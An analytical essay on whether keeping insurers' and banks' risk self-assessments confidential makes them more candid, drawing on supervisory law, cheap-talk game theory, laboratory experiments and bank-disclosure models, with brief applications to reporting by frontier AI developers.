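# Whether confidentiality makes corporate risk self-assessments more candid

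## What is the claim, and which reports does it concern?

Insurers and banks in most large economies must write down, usually once a year, what could go wrong with them and whether they have enough money to survive it. Such a document is a self-assessment, a firm's own written judgment of the risks it runs or creates and how well it controls them. The firm submits it to a supervisor, a public authority that continuously monitors individual firms and can restrict them. Many of these documents are confidential reports, which only the supervisor may read and which the law shields from publication. Companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models have recently come under similar duties, which has reopened the question of who should read such reports.

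A common argument for confidentiality is that firms write more frankly about their risks when the public cannot read the reports. Suppose a bank's risk officer knows that the bank has no good estimate of what it would lose if office buildings fell by a third in value. If the bank published that admission, depositors might leave and investors might sell. A rival could show it to the bank's clients, and a lawyer for angry shareholders could use it in court. Unlike these readers, the supervisor can fix the problem, and it needs the admission to do so. If only the supervisor could read the report, most of the risk of including the admission would disappear.

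The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, made this argument in a rule it proposed in August 2026. The OCC (2026) warned that poorly controlled disclosure could drive away a bank's customers, investors and business partners and might even start a run. It said banks would then become "apprehensive about openly sharing information" with their examiners, and examiners would hold back criticism.

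The claim is that a firm will tell a supervisor more about a risk in private than it would publish about the same risk. A private report could meet that standard and still be poor, which accounts for much of the difficulty in testing the claim.

### The insurer's report and the bank's report

The insurer's version is the Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA). US states supervise insurers, and their commissioners write common rules through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In its guidance manual, the NAIC (2025) describes the ORSA as a confidential internal assessment of the material risks in an insurer's current business plan and of whether its capital can support them. An insurer carries it out at least once a year and sends a summary to the commissioner. Insurers with less than $500 million in annual premiums are generally exempt if their group's premiums are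 also below $1 billion.

The summary has three sections. In the first, the insurer describes who is responsible for managing risk, how much risk the board will accept, and what limits apply. In the second, it reports the size of each material risk, in normal conditions and under stress. In the third, it compares the capital it needs with the capital it has, now and over the years of its business plan. The insurer picks its own stress scenarios, as there is no standard set, and has discretion over how to describe its risk management. The commissioner may comment on both and may ask for supporting papers.

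An executive, normally the chief risk officer, signs the summary and attests, to the best of their belief and knowledge, that the insurer applies the risk management process it describes and that the board or one of its committees has received a copy. The attestation doesn't cover whether the list of risks is complete or whether the conclusions are what the staff really think. However, NAIC asks that the content be consistent with what senior management or the board hears about risk, so an examiner can check one against the other.

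European insurers file a similar report. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2015) requires it to contain the results of the assessment and the insurer's conclusions, the methods and main assumptions, and a comparison of the insurer's overall solvency needs with its own funds and its capital requirement (the amount of loss-absorbing own funds it must hold). Insurers must also discuss how far the standard calculation of that requirement misses risks they run, and quantify any significant gap.

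Banks carry out an Internal Capital Adequacy Assessment Process, or ICAAP, a term supervisors also use for the documents it produces. In its July 2026 guide for the large euro-area banks it supervises, the ECB (2026) makes the bank's management body responsible for the process and expects the bank to identify all its material risks. The bank sends the package to its Joint Supervisory Team, the group of examiners assigned to it. The ECB (2026) explained in a separate clarification that most of the package is internal documentation of processes and methods, which the bank generally need not approve again before sending. The exception is the capital adequacy statement, a short formal document addressed to the supervisor, which the management body must agree and sign. There is no reason to expect the internal documentation and the signed statement to be equally frank.

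### What keeps the reports secret

The legal protection for the American ORSA is unusually strong. NAIC's *Risk Management and Own Risk and Solvency Assessment Model Act* (2012) is a template that each state enacts as its own law. Its confidentiality section bars the public from getting the report from the insurance department through an open-records request, and bars private litigants from subpoenaing the department's copy or using it as evidence. The commissioner may share the report with other regulators that agree in writing to keep it confidential, and may use it in an enforcement case, but may not otherwise publish it without the insurer's written consent.

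The stated reasons for this confidentiality are commercial and do not include encouraging frankness. The model act includes a legislative finding that the report will contain trade secrets whose publication could harm the insurer or put it at a competitive disadvantage, and *California Insurance Code section 935.1* repeats it almost word for word. The NAIC manual likewise justifies confidentiality by citing the "proprietary and forward-looking information" that the reports are likely to contain. The act's wording generally follows a confidentiality template from 1999 that, according to the NAIC's *Insurance Data Security Model Law (#668) FAQs*, more than a dozen model laws share. Insurers also wanted the protection. Trade groups helped draft the act, and Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Adopts ORSA Model Act* (2012) reports the NAIC's belief that the act should satisfy insurers' concerns about confidentiality.

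So ORSA secrecy should not be treated as designed to produce candor. NCOIL's *Insurance Compliance Self-Evaluative Privilege Model Act* (1998), from a national council of state legislators, is closer to that idea. It creates a legal privilege for insurers' audits of their own compliance, and its stated purpose is to encourage companies to conduct them.

In American banking, the protection is older and patchier. Peter Conti-Brown, co-author of a history of bank supervision, explains its basis in Brookings' *The curse of confidential supervisory information*. Congress made it a crime for examiners to disclose what they learn. It also exempted examination, operating and condition reports from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. The Federal Reserve added its own theory that supervisory information is government property and that a bank revealing it without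 permission therefore commits something like theft.

Courts then added the bank examination privilege, which lets a supervisor refuse to hand over examination material in a lawsuit. The leading case is the D.C. Circuit's *In re Subpoena Served Upon Comptroller of Currency* (1992). Shareholders of the bank group Fleet/Norstar alleged that its officers had made unduly optimistic statements about bad loans as the New England property market fell, and they sought the examiners' reports as proof. The judges called the privilege qualified and sent the dispute over the reports back to the lower court for proper weighing. But they ordered the agencies to produce the factual portions of examiners' notes from interviews with the bank's people. The examiners' opinions therefore had more protection than the facts bankers had told them, which is odd if the privilege is meant to encourage bankers to talk.

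The privilege has other limits. A litigant who shows a strong enough need can overcome it, only the regulator can assert it, and in some lawsuits state law applies instead. *Why the Bank Examination Privilege Doesn't Work as Intended* describes a case against Porter Bancorp in which a federal court in Kentucky applied state law, found that it provided no such privilege, and held that federal examination records were unprotected. The parties settled before the court could reconsider. Confidential material also leaks. Tahyar (2018), in *Are Banking Regulators Special?*, lists several leaks, including 47.5 hours of recordings an examiner made of private discussions about Goldman Sachs.

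Whether a document is confidential can also depend on who holds the copy. Under the rule the OCC has proposed, a business plan that a bank wrote for its own purposes would be confidential supervisory information in the agency's files but not on the bank's own computers. A careful bank lawyer who knows all this will not assume that an awkward sentence will stay private forever. If confidential bank reports turn out to be guarded in what they disclose, imperfect secrecy may be part of the reason.

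### Supervisors and their critics

Esther George, a former examiner who went on to run the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, gave two reasons for keeping bank examinations confidential in *Confidentially Speaking* (2020). Publishing some findings, such as a weakness in a bank's critical systems, could endanger the bank. Confidentiality can also build trust, "enabling frank dialogue" and making managers more likely to cooperate. Judges have reasoned similarly. In the Fleet/Norstar opinion, quoted in *The Basics of the Bank Examination Privilege* (Epstein, Scheffel and Vlietstra, 2016), the court wrote that bank managers must be "open and forthcoming" with examiners and examiners "frank" in return.

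These statements are based on experience, and neither the speech nor the proposed rule includes a measurement of how much more bankers say in confidence. The experience is some evidence, since examiners see both what a bank tells them and what it publishes. But examiners also have a stake in the answer, because the same rules keep their own work confidential.

The critics begin with that second point. Conti-Brown thinks the public accountability that ought to balance secrecy is "almost completely missing". Examiners may know of practices that cheat a bank's customers, and investors cannot learn what supervisors think of a bank whose shares they own. Agencies have refused to give historians records more than a century old. Gannon, Steele and Tahyar, two bank lawyers and a former Treasury official who say they seldom agree on policy, agree in *For Meaningful Reform to Take Root, Regulators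 Must Exit the Shadows* that confidentiality regularly shields supervisory staff rather than the bank. They would still protect trade secrets and national security matters.

Both critiques are consistent with bankers speaking more freely in private. They object mostly to the drawbacks of secrecy, and their remedies follow from that. Brookings offers a range of them, from abolishing the secrecy to publishing everything after some years. George gave a "qualified yes" to more disclosure, chiefly for the largest banks, whose investors pay attention. She also recalled that when Citi made a large provision against its Latin American loans in the late 1980s, many people expected markets to punish it, but they reacted well. Investors had been wondering whether the big banks were setting enough aside. The argument for secrecy assumes that readers punish bad news, but here they had already guessed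 at it, though one case proves little.

Regulators have since moved partway toward disclosure. The OCC now concedes that its rules put too much weight on confidentiality, but its bulletin to banks, *Bank Supervision* (2026), still calls protection from disclosure "necessary for the candid information exchange" on which supervision depends. The OCC proposes to stop withholding most records once they are 25 years old because, it says, the people involved have mostly left by then and the criticisms no longer apply. The FDIC has made a similar proposal, according to Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026). Dailey (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, has also argued that broad secrecy designations hinder the sharing of information about risks.

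Most of this debate concerns examination reports, which supervisors write about banks, whereas a firm writes an ORSA or an ICAAP about itself. The argument may also apply to these self-assessments, but a manager answering an examiner's questions in person is doing something different from a department drafting a report for signature.

In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to AI models that developers use inside their own companies, for instance to help build the next model. They suggest that outside reviewers can agree to keep a review confidential, which lowers the risk to the developer's reputation and can make reviews "more open and collaborative". They add that pressure to publish could discourage a company from examining its own practices too closely, because it might then have to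 disclose what it found. This claim is stronger than the bankers', because if it is right, publicity reduces what the firm knows as well as what it writes. Charnock and colleagues also acknowledge that secrecy cannot stop a regulator from finding a company's practices inadequate, and that a developer could understate its risks if no outsider can check.

### What counts as candor

Candor here means how fully a report states what the firm's own staff know and believe about its risks, including what is unfavorable to the firm. Nobody can observe this directly, but there are signs of it. A candid report names the firm's own weaknesses, gives figures specific to the firm, and sometimes includes conclusions that management would rather not have reached. It changes from year to year as the business changes, and its forecasts hold up reasonably well over time. Boilerplate, the opposite of candor,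 is text so general, copied, or unchanged from year to year that it would fit almost any firm.

Here are two invented paragraphs on hurricane risk, from an imaginary home insurer on the Gulf coast. The first is boilerplate.

> The Company is exposed to catastrophe risk. It manages this risk through prudent underwriting, a comprehensive reinsurance program and regular oversight by the Risk Committee. Management considers the exposure to be within appetite and will continue to monitor developments.

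The second is candid.

> Our model puts the loss from a once-in-a-century hurricane at $410 million, of which reinsurers would pay $300 million. We think this estimate is too low. The model predicted a loss of $70 million from last year's storm, which cost us $95 million. The same percentage error on the larger storm would mean a loss of about $556 million and leave us to pay $256 million. Our own funds exceed the capital requirement by only $180 million. We rated this risk moderate last year and now rate it high.

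Every sentence of the first paragraph could be true of the second company, which is why boilerplate is hard to punish as a falsehood. The signs of candor also don't prove whether a report is candid. A firm can give precise figures about hurricanes and leave out a worse problem in its claims department, and an honest forecast can turn out wrong.

A bland paragraph also has several possible causes. The staff may know the model is bad and keep quiet, which is concealment. They may never have compared the model with last year's storm, and so not know it is bad. Or they may know and be willing to say so, but someone filled in a template from an earlier year. Confidentiality most directly affects concealment. It might also reduce ignorance, if Charnock and colleagues are right that fear of publication stops firms from looking for problems. It does not fix a bad template. Telling these causes apart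 requires the firm's internal papers, which a supervisor can demand but outsiders rarely see unless the firm has failed or ended up in court.

### Why the claim is hard to test

The obvious test would compare a firm's confidential report with any public report it has made on the same risk. But outsiders cannot read the confidential report, and a public one seldom exists. They mostly have general descriptions from the supervisors who receive the confidential reports.

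Suppose candor could be scored from 0 to 10, and a supervisor's description suggests that confidential reports deserve a 3. If the same firms would have scored 1 in public, confidentiality helped a good deal, though the reports are still poor. If they would have scored 3 anyway, it had no effect, and if they would have scored 5, it did harm. Since the description fits all three cases, boilerplate in confidential reports shows only that confidentiality is not sufficient for candor, not that it has no effect. Similarly, a frank confidential report does not show that confidentiality made it frank. Telling these cases apart requires a comparison, ideally one in which the readers of a report changed while the firm and its risks stayed much the same.

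## Does a second audience make a firm more or less honest?

Outside readers can make a firm either less candid or more honest. Defenders of confidentiality argue that these readers could punish a firm for being frank. But their presence can also deter lying, because a lie that would have helped the firm in private can hurt it when others read it too. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, worked out when each of these happens.

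Cheap talk is a statement that has no direct consequences for the speaker and that nobody can verify. A false figure in a risk report can bring penalties, so the report is not pure cheap talk. But an admission that the staff distrust their own hurricane model comes close, because if the firm left it out, an outsider would struggle to show that anyone held that opinion.

### The model

A firm knows whether its risk is high (state 1) or low (state 2), but the two readers of its report don't. Each reader chooses between two responses and wants the one that fits the firm's actual risk. A supervisor, for instance, wants to intervene in a high-risk firm and leave a low-risk one alone. The report affects the firm only through what the readers come to believe.

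Let v1 be a high-risk firm's payoff when the supervisor responds to the true state, and let v2 be the same payoff for a low-risk firm. Let w1 and w2 be the corresponding payoffs from the second reader. A firm gets zero from a reader who responds to the wrong state, so it wants the reader to know the truth when the payoff is positive and would rather fool the reader when it is negative.

Suppose the supervisor believes whatever the firm writes in private. A high-risk firm gets v1 by telling the truth and zero by lying, so it tells the truth if v1 is at least zero. A low-risk firm does so if v2 is at least zero. If either number is negative, one kind of firm imitates the other. The supervisor can work this out, so it ignores the report and acts on what it believed beforehand. A public report also reaches the second audience, whose response adds w1 to the high-risk firm's payoff from honesty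 and w2 to the low-risk firm's. Honesty is then stable if v1 + w1 and v2 + w2 are both at least zero.

A firm that would be honest with each reader alone will therefore also be honest with both together, because the sum of non-negative numbers is non-negative (Farrell and Gibbons's Proposition 1). But a firm that is honest with both together might not be honest with each alone, because a large positive number can outweigh a small negative one.

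There are five possible cases when a firm has two readers. Under full communication, the firm is honest with each reader alone and therefore in public too. Under no communication, it is honest neither in private nor in public. In one-sided discipline, it would be honest with only one of the readers in private, but that reader's presence keeps it honest in public. In mutual discipline, it would lie to either reader alone but tells the truth to both together. In subversion, it would be honest with one reader in private but is not honest in public because the other reader is present. Farrell and Gibbons's example of subversion is a letter of recommendation, whose writer may be less honest if the candidate will read it.

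### Two examples

The table gives the firm's gain from being believed when it tells the truth. A lie that both readers believe gives it zero.

| Second reader | True state | From supervisor | From second reader | Total in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | High risk | 1 | −4 | −3 |
| Investors | Low risk | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Labor union | High risk | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| Labor union | Low risk | 3 | −1 | 2 |

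When the second audience is investors, a high-risk firm becomes less honest. The supervisor helps a high-risk firm fix its problem and leaves a low-risk firm alone, so both report honestly in private. But investors sell when they learn that risk is high. In public, a high-risk firm would get a payoff of −3 from telling the truth and 0 from lying, so it claims to be low-risk. Low-risk firms truthfully report the same thing, so the supervisor can no longer tell the two apart, as it could in private. People who argue for confidentiality assume this case, which is called subversion.

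When the second audience is a union, the firm always wants the supervisor to think it is safe, because the supervisor makes risky firms raise capital. It always wants the union to think it is in trouble, because the union will then ask for smaller raises. In private, it would tell the supervisor it is safe and the union it is in trouble, and neither would believe it. In public, it has to tell both the same thing. Telling the truth publicly is worth 1 to a high-risk firm and 2 to a low-risk firm, and lying is worth nothing to either, so the firm is honest. Farrell and Gibbons give a similar example of mutual discipline, in which a firm faces bond raters and a union.

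Publicity produces honesty in the table because of a fairly special arrangement, in which the union matters more to the firm when risk is high and the supervisor matters more when risk is low. Opposite temptations alone would not be enough. If the firm's stake with each reader were the same size in both states, say −2 at high risk and 2 at low risk with the supervisor, and 3 and −3 with the union, the totals would be 1 and −1, and low-risk firms would lie.

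### Which example fits an insurer or an AI developer?

For real firms, one can only guess the numbers from the firms' incentives. The numbers for an insurer's investors and large customers probably have the same signs as those for the investors in the table, since they all prefer good news to bad. Other readers may resemble the union. For example, an insurer that wants to raise premiums would like the officials who approve them to think that storms have become more expensive. It is harder to say whether that wish ever outweighs what the insurer wants its investors and customers to think.

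An AI developer's readers are more mixed. Customers may leave a developer that reports a severe risk, and lawmakers may restrict it, but some investors may take a report of dangerous capabilities as evidence of a powerful product, which gives the developer a reason to exaggerate to them. The developer has a reason to tell the truth in both states to companies that build on its model, because if they know where it fails they can add safeguards, which also spares the developer some accidents. The table's signs for investors are probably still the best single guess for an AI developer, though a less certain one than for an insurer.

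The supervisor's numbers matter more than the investors'. The investor example assumes that v1 is positive, so a high-risk firm wants its supervisor to know its risk. But a supervisor who learns of a high risk can demand more capital or stop the firm from doing something profitable. If v1 is −2 instead of 1 and the investors' numbers stay the same, a high-risk firm gets −2 from telling the truth in private and −6 in public, so it lies in both cases and secrecy makes no difference.

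So secrecy helps only if the firm does not gain by misleading the supervisor. In the model, v1 and v2 must both be at least zero, and publicity must push at least one total below zero. The OCC's warning about runs and lost customers concerns the investors' column, so it is no evidence that the supervisor's column is positive. That depends on how supervisors respond to bad news, which is the subject of models of bank examination.

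### Partly honest reports

With only two states, a report is either fully honest or worthless. Goltsman and Pavlov (2008), in *How to Talk to Multiple Audiences*, let the state take any value from 0 to 1. Each reader chooses a response on a scale, and the response it prefers differs from the one the firm prefers by a fixed amount, the reader's bias. In private, a firm facing a biased reader can credibly say only that its risk lies in some range, and the ranges generally get wider as the bias grows. In public, a firm that cares equally about both readers reports as it would to a single reader whose bias is the average of theirs.

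Suppose that all levels of risk from 0 to 1 are equally likely and that each party's loss is the square of the distance from the response it wants. The supervisor wants to treat the firm 0.1 more cautiously than the firm would like, and investors want to treat it 0.5 more cautiously. In private, the firm can credibly tell the supervisor only whether its risk is above or below 0.7. In public, the gap averages 0.3, which is too large for the firm to credibly tell either audience anything about its risk. Confidentiality helps in this example, but the supervisor still can't tell a risk of 0.1 from a risk of 0.6.

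If the biases were 0.3 and −0.3, they would cancel, and the firm could reveal its exact risk in public but could tell neither reader anything credible in private. Goltsman and Pavlov also show that combining public and private messages can often convey more than either alone. A firm could do this, for example, by publishing a report with a confidential annex.

Proposition 1 also needs a qualification when reports can be partly honest. McLean's master's thesis, *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (2008), added a third state to Farrell and Gibbons's model. In some versions, the sender can credibly tell each reader something in private but nothing in public. McLean suggests the example of someone pitching a plan to two sponsors who share the aim but disagree completely about the method.

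### Why firms might want secrecy

A firm can want secrecy in both of the examples above, so insurers' support for keeping ORSAs secret doesn't show that secrecy lets them be candid.

The firm wants a private channel when investors are the second reader, so that it can get the supervisor's help without frightening them. When the second reader is the union, the firm may want a private channel to avoid saying anything useful. Suppose that without a credible report the supervisor treats the firm as low-risk and the union treats it as high-risk. Both responses can be reasonable because the supervisor and the union worry about different mistakes. A firm that reveals nothing then gets 3 in either state, from the union if its risk is high and from the supervisor if its risk is low. Honest public reporting would give it only 1 or 2. Farrell and Gibbons expect a sender in this position to refuse to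 speak in public but still be willing to make "necessarily meaningless" statements in private.

### When the firm can prove what it says

Koessler (2008), in *Lobbying with two audiences*, found that mutual discipline disappears if the firm can prove its statements. In the union example, a low-risk firm gains 3 if the supervisor knows the truth, so it proves that its risk is low. High-risk firms cannot fake this proof, so the supervisor concludes that a firm without it is high-risk. The supervisor therefore learns the truth in private, and the union no longer needs to be present.

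The problem in the investor example also disappears if firms can prove how risky they are. Low-risk firms prove it to everyone, and a firm that stays silent reveals that it is high-risk, so the supervisor no longer loses information when assessments are public.

Koessler found a new case in which the sender reveals everything to each reader in private but not to both in public. Take v1 = −3, v2 = 1, w1 = 1 and w2 = −3, and suppose the supervisor needs more evidence than the union before it treats a firm as high-risk. In private, a low-risk firm proves its state to the supervisor and a high-risk firm proves its state to the union, so each reader can interpret silence correctly. In public, proof would leave either kind of firm with −2, and at least one kind would prefer to stay silent, however the readers interpreted silence. According to Koessler, the sender is always better off in public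 in this case, so a firm that volunteers to publish may have poor motives too.

How much of this applies to risk reports depends on what firms can prove. An insurer can document how much capital it holds, but an AI developer will find it much harder to prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If safe developers cannot prove that they are safe, outsiders cannot distinguish their silence from that of other developers. Outside verification might provide some of that proof.

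### A laboratory test

*Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* (Battaglini and Makarov, 2010) tested the theory on 48 Princeton students. In each round, a computer tossed a coin and showed the result to a sender, who then sent the message "heads" or "tails" and could lie. A receiver saw the message and chose between two actions. The students played 18 rounds in pairs, with six different sets of payoffs, then 20 rounds in groups of three, in which one message went to two receivers. Each of the five three-player games combined two of the earlier games, so the experimenters could see what effect the second receiver had. The computer reshuffled roles and partners every round. Students earned around 40 to 60 cents a round on average, plus a $10 show-up fee.

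The table shows how often senders told the truth. In theory, they do so 100% of the time where honesty is stable and 50% of the time elsewhere, since a message that is right half the time carries no information about a coin toss.

| Case | To first receiver alone | To second receiver alone | To both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 97% | 96% | 100% |
| One-sided discipline | 96% | 72% | 92% |
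| Mutual discipline | 43% | 63% | 94% |
| Subversion | 97% | 72% | 80% |
| No communication | 72% | 63% | 56% |

Mutual discipline worked almost as well as the theory predicts. The payoffs in that case were similar to those in the union example, with −10 and 20 points with one receiver and 20 and −10 with the other. Subversion also appeared, but honesty fell by only about a third as much as predicted.

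The receivers' behavior is more worrying for anyone who hopes to learn from public reports. In the subversion game, the receiver whose interests matched the sender's acted on the message 97% of the time in private but only 22% of the time in public, even though senders still told the truth in 80% of the public rounds. Senders had a motive to fool the other receiver however the coin landed, so this receiver may have expected a lie and done the opposite of what the message suggested. Most of the damage seems to have come from distrust rather than lying. Under one-sided discipline, the second receiver also acted on the message only 17% of the time, although it was true 92% of the time. Battaglini and Makarov think these players saw their own conflict with the sender and forgot that the other receiver was keeping the sender honest. Players made fewer of these mistakes with practice.

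In ten comparisons between a private game and its public version, senders changed their behavior as the theory predicts in all ten, and receivers did so in eight. This is good evidence for the direction of the effects, but it doesn't show how large they would be in a real firm, because a student deciding whether to lie for 50 cents is in a different position from a legal department editing a draft.

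Other experiments also find more honesty than theory predicts. In *Cheap talk with multiple strategically interacting audiences*, Li and Peeters had a sender play an established company with reasons to understate the size of its market to two possible competitors. The messages still carried true information and the competitors used it, but their decisions about entering the market were no better than those they could have made without messages. Most such games restrict players to a few fixed messages. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* reports that both the extra honesty and the exaggeration persist when people write free text, as they do in risk reports.

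### What the model leaves out

Farrell and Gibbons deliberately leave out reputation, but insurers and banks report every year, and later losses may reveal that an earlier report was too optimistic. A supervisor could then distrust the firm for years, which would give the firm a reason to be honest in private even if v1 is negative.

The threat is weaker than it looks, though, because after a lie both sides may prefer to make up and start again. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) studies endlessly repeated cheap talk in which the parties can agree to start again. If their interests conflict even slightly, the receiver always does worse, by at least some minimum amount, than the best it could do through repetition without that option. A supervisor who has to work with the same managers next year is in much the same position.

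The model also treats the firm's knowledge as given, so it leaves out Charnock and colleagues' worry that publicity discourages companies from looking for problems.

Finally, the model assumes a single author, while a large company's risk report has dozens. In *Decentralized Advice*, Feddersen and Gradwohl studied advisers who want the same thing and each hold a piece of the evidence. In their example, experts advise two cities on whether to build solar plants. The experts favor building if a plant has at least a 50% chance of being cost-effective. One city manager requires 75% and the other only 25%.

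Suppose only the cautious manager sees each expert's vote. An expert's vote then makes a difference only when most of the others have already reported good news. In that situation the expert wants the plant built whatever their own evidence shows, so they always vote yes and the manager learns nothing. If both managers see the votes, a vote can also make a difference when most of the news is bad. An expert's own evidence gives some indication of which situation they are in, and honest voting can then be the best policy for everyone.

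This works only if the experts vote at the same time and the managers see every vote. In companies, though, departments send draft risk reports upward, and managers and lawyers merge them into one text for an executive to sign. In Feddersen and Gradwohl's model, a single merged message typically conveys at most part of what the advisers know, whether it has one reader or two.

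## Why would a firm shade a report that only its supervisor reads?

Secrecy keeps bad news from investors, but the supervisor can still act on it. A bank that admits to a serious weakness may have to raise capital or cut its dividend. For many large banks, a formula partly links what they report to the capital they need. They estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year, and that estimate helps determine how much capital they must hold against the loan.

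*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) gives an example. A bank that estimates a borrower's chance of default at 0.38% must hold capital equal to 5.19% of the unsecured loan. At 0.54%, it must hold 6.09%. On €1 billion of such loans, the lower estimate reduces the required capital by €9 million, even if only the supervisor sees the estimate.

In the two-audience model, secrecy does not make such a bank more honest. Defenders of secrecy therefore need to explain why a bank would tell its supervisor something that costs it money.

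### Prescott's case for secrecy

Prescott (2008), in *Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?*, argued that if supervisors had to publish what they learn about banks, it would cost them more to learn it. Prescott and Slivinski (2009), in *The Costs and Benefits of Bank Supervisory Disclosure*, explain the reasoning. A supervisor can't see everything that goes on in a bank, so it depends partly on what the bank provides. If the supervisor publishes its findings, a bank that reveals a problem has to deal with both the supervisor and the market's reaction. Neither matters much to a healthy bank. The prospect of a market reaction therefore discourages banks from talking when they have problems, which is when the supervisor most needs to hear from them. The supervisor must then either accept worse information or spend more on collecting it.

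Confidentiality can make a bank more candid even if the bank dislikes reporting its problems. Hiding a problem takes effort and may fail, so suppose it costs the bank $5 million. If dealing with the supervisor would cost $3 million and the market reaction another $4 million, the bank will report the problem in confidence but hide it if the supervisor would publish the report, because the total would then be $7 million. If dealing with the supervisor would cost $6 million, the bank will hide the problem either way. Confidentiality therefore makes a difference only when hiding a problem costs more than dealing with the supervisor but less than dealing with both the supervisor and the market.

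Prescott would also bar banks from publishing their own examination results, as American law already does. US supervisors rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and exposure to market risk. If banks could publish their ratings, those rated 1 would do so at once, those rated 2 would follow to avoid being mistaken for a 3, and so on until people could identify the weakest banks because they hadn't published, as in Koessler's model. Letting banks publish would have about the same effect as making the supervisor publish, and weak banks would become just as guarded with examiners.

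The unraveling depends on investors trusting the rating, which they can do because it comes from the supervisor. A firm writes its own self-assessment, so publishing a flattering one would prove much less and put less pressure on other firms to publish theirs. But a firm that planned to publish its self-assessment would write it for investors from the start.

Prescott and Slivinski make an exception for the 2009 stress test of the 19 largest US banks, because its purpose was to reassure investors, which a secret result couldn't do. They also acknowledge that publishing routine findings might push supervisors to act earlier on a failing bank. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors' Examination Ratings* (2024) favors publishing parts of the ratings, arguing that opacity makes it harder for investors to price risk and that market discipline would complement the supervisor's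 work. Publication could have both these benefits and the cost Prescott describes, and his argument doesn't show which is larger.

### Honesty in exchange for leniency

In Prescott's model, the supervisor's response to a problem is as secret as the problem itself. But investors notice when a bank suddenly issues shares or stops paying dividends. In *Disclosure of Stress Test Results*, Berlin (2015) analyzed the case where outsiders can see the supervisor's actions. He found that secrecy then produces honesty only if the supervisor also practices forbearance, which means acting less severely on bad news than the news alone would warrant.

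Banks in the model are either sound or weak, and each bank knows which it is. A sound bank runs its business carefully in any case. A weak bank does so only if its owners have enough of their own money at stake, so the supervisor wants it to raise capital. Capital is expensive, so the bank would rather not. The supervisor can pay to examine a bank, and the examination reveals which type it is with probability m and reveals nothing otherwise.

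Consider a weak bank deciding what to tell the supervisor in private. If it claims to be sound, the supervisor examines it. With probability m the supervisor finds out and makes it raise capital. With probability 1 − m the claim stands, and the supervisor then lets the bank carry on without new capital with some probability, p_h. The lie therefore works with probability (1 − m) × p_h. If the bank confesses instead, the supervisor spares it with probability p_l. A liar who gets caught faces no extra penalty, since the worst the supervisor can do is to demand the capital that the bank should have raised anyway. So the bank confesses only if

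p_l ≥ (1 − m) × p_h.

If the supervisor spares every bank whose claim to be sound it cannot refute (p_h = 1), it must also spare at least 40% of the banks that admit they are unsound when m is 0.6, but only 10% when m is 0.9. Berlin suggests that in practice, sparing a bank may mean giving it more time to raise the capital.

Suppose there are 100 banks, 20 of them weak, and m is 0.6. To get honest answers, the supervisor must let 8 of the 20 weak banks carry on with too little capital. The same number would have escaped if all 20 had lied, so honesty by itself doesn't make the banks any safer. It does make supervision cheaper, because the supervisor has to examine only the 80 banks that claim to be sound. Lenders know that 8 of the 88 banks that raised no capital are weak, but they can't tell which, so they charge all 88 somewhat more.

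If the supervisor publishes everything, no weak bank admits its weakness, because the supervisor would announce it and demand that the bank raise capital. All 100 banks claim to be sound, and the supervisor examines them all. With m at 0.6, it learns nothing about 40 of them. Berlin assumes that it's better for all 40 to raise capital than for none to, so they all raise it. The 8 weak banks among them end up with enough capital and the 32 sound ones with more than they need.

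| Policy | Chance an examination works (m) | Weak banks with too little capital | Sound banks with needless capital | Banks examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy and leniency | 0.6 | 8 | 0 | 80 |
| Disclosure | 0.6 | 0 | 32 | 100 |
| Secrecy and leniency | 0.9 | 2 | 0 | 80 |
| Disclosure | 0.9 | 0 | 8 | 100 |

The table shows why Berlin finds disclosure more attractive when the supervisor's own model is poor. Secrecy always saves 20 examinations, but the mistakes under both policies become four times as common when m falls from 0.9 to 0.6. By assumption, disclosure's mistakes do less damage than those of secrecy, so its advantage grows as mistakes become more common. Let G be the average gain per bank from making every bank raise capital rather than none, q the share of banks that are weak, and c the cost of an examination. Disclosure is better if

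(1 − m) × G > q × c.

If G equals c and a fifth of banks are weak, disclosure is better when m is below 0.8. If capital is so expensive that G is negative, secrecy is always better.

A supervisor with a poor model has the least chance of catching a liar, so it must offer the most leniency to elicit honesty, although it also has the most to learn from honest banks. Berlin finds that below a certain value of m, even a supervisor that keeps everything secret should stop trying to elicit honesty and make every bank raise capital. Supervisors who are new to an industry, such as those of AI developers, may well be in this position.

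### What the result depends on

The result depends heavily on the limit on punishment. A supervisor that could impose very large penalties for lying could get honest answers with almost no leniency, and secrecy would always be the better policy. The penalties needn't be enormous if examinations are fairly good. With m at 0.6, a fine worth two-thirds of what the bank gains by escaping would be enough, because a 60% chance of paying that fine offsets a 40% chance of keeping the full gain. Berlin thinks it realistic that a supervisor concerned with the whole economy would hesitate to impose hugely wasteful penalties for a misleading statement.

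The visibility of the supervisor's actions matters as much. When those actions are secret, Berlin reaches the same conclusion as Prescott, that disclosure is undesirable. In practice, investors can probably see some of a supervisor's responses to a self-assessment but not others. They will notice if an insurer has to raise capital, but they may never hear that the supervisor told it to rebuild its hurricane model. Keeping self-assessments confidential should work better for problems that the supervisor can address without investors noticing.

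The supervisor must also keep its promises. Once a bank has admitted that it is weak, the supervisor would do better to make it raise capital after all, but the model assumes that the supervisor can commit not to. A bank that doubts that commitment has no reason to admit weakness, even in complete secrecy. This may be the hardest condition to meet in practice, since a supervisor can hardly announce that it will exempt a fixed share of weak banks from raising capital.

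### German banks' estimates of default

Both theories assume that banks want to look safer to their supervisors than they are. Behn and colleagues tested this assumption with default estimates that German banks reported to the Bundesbank, the country's central bank, for its supervisory work.

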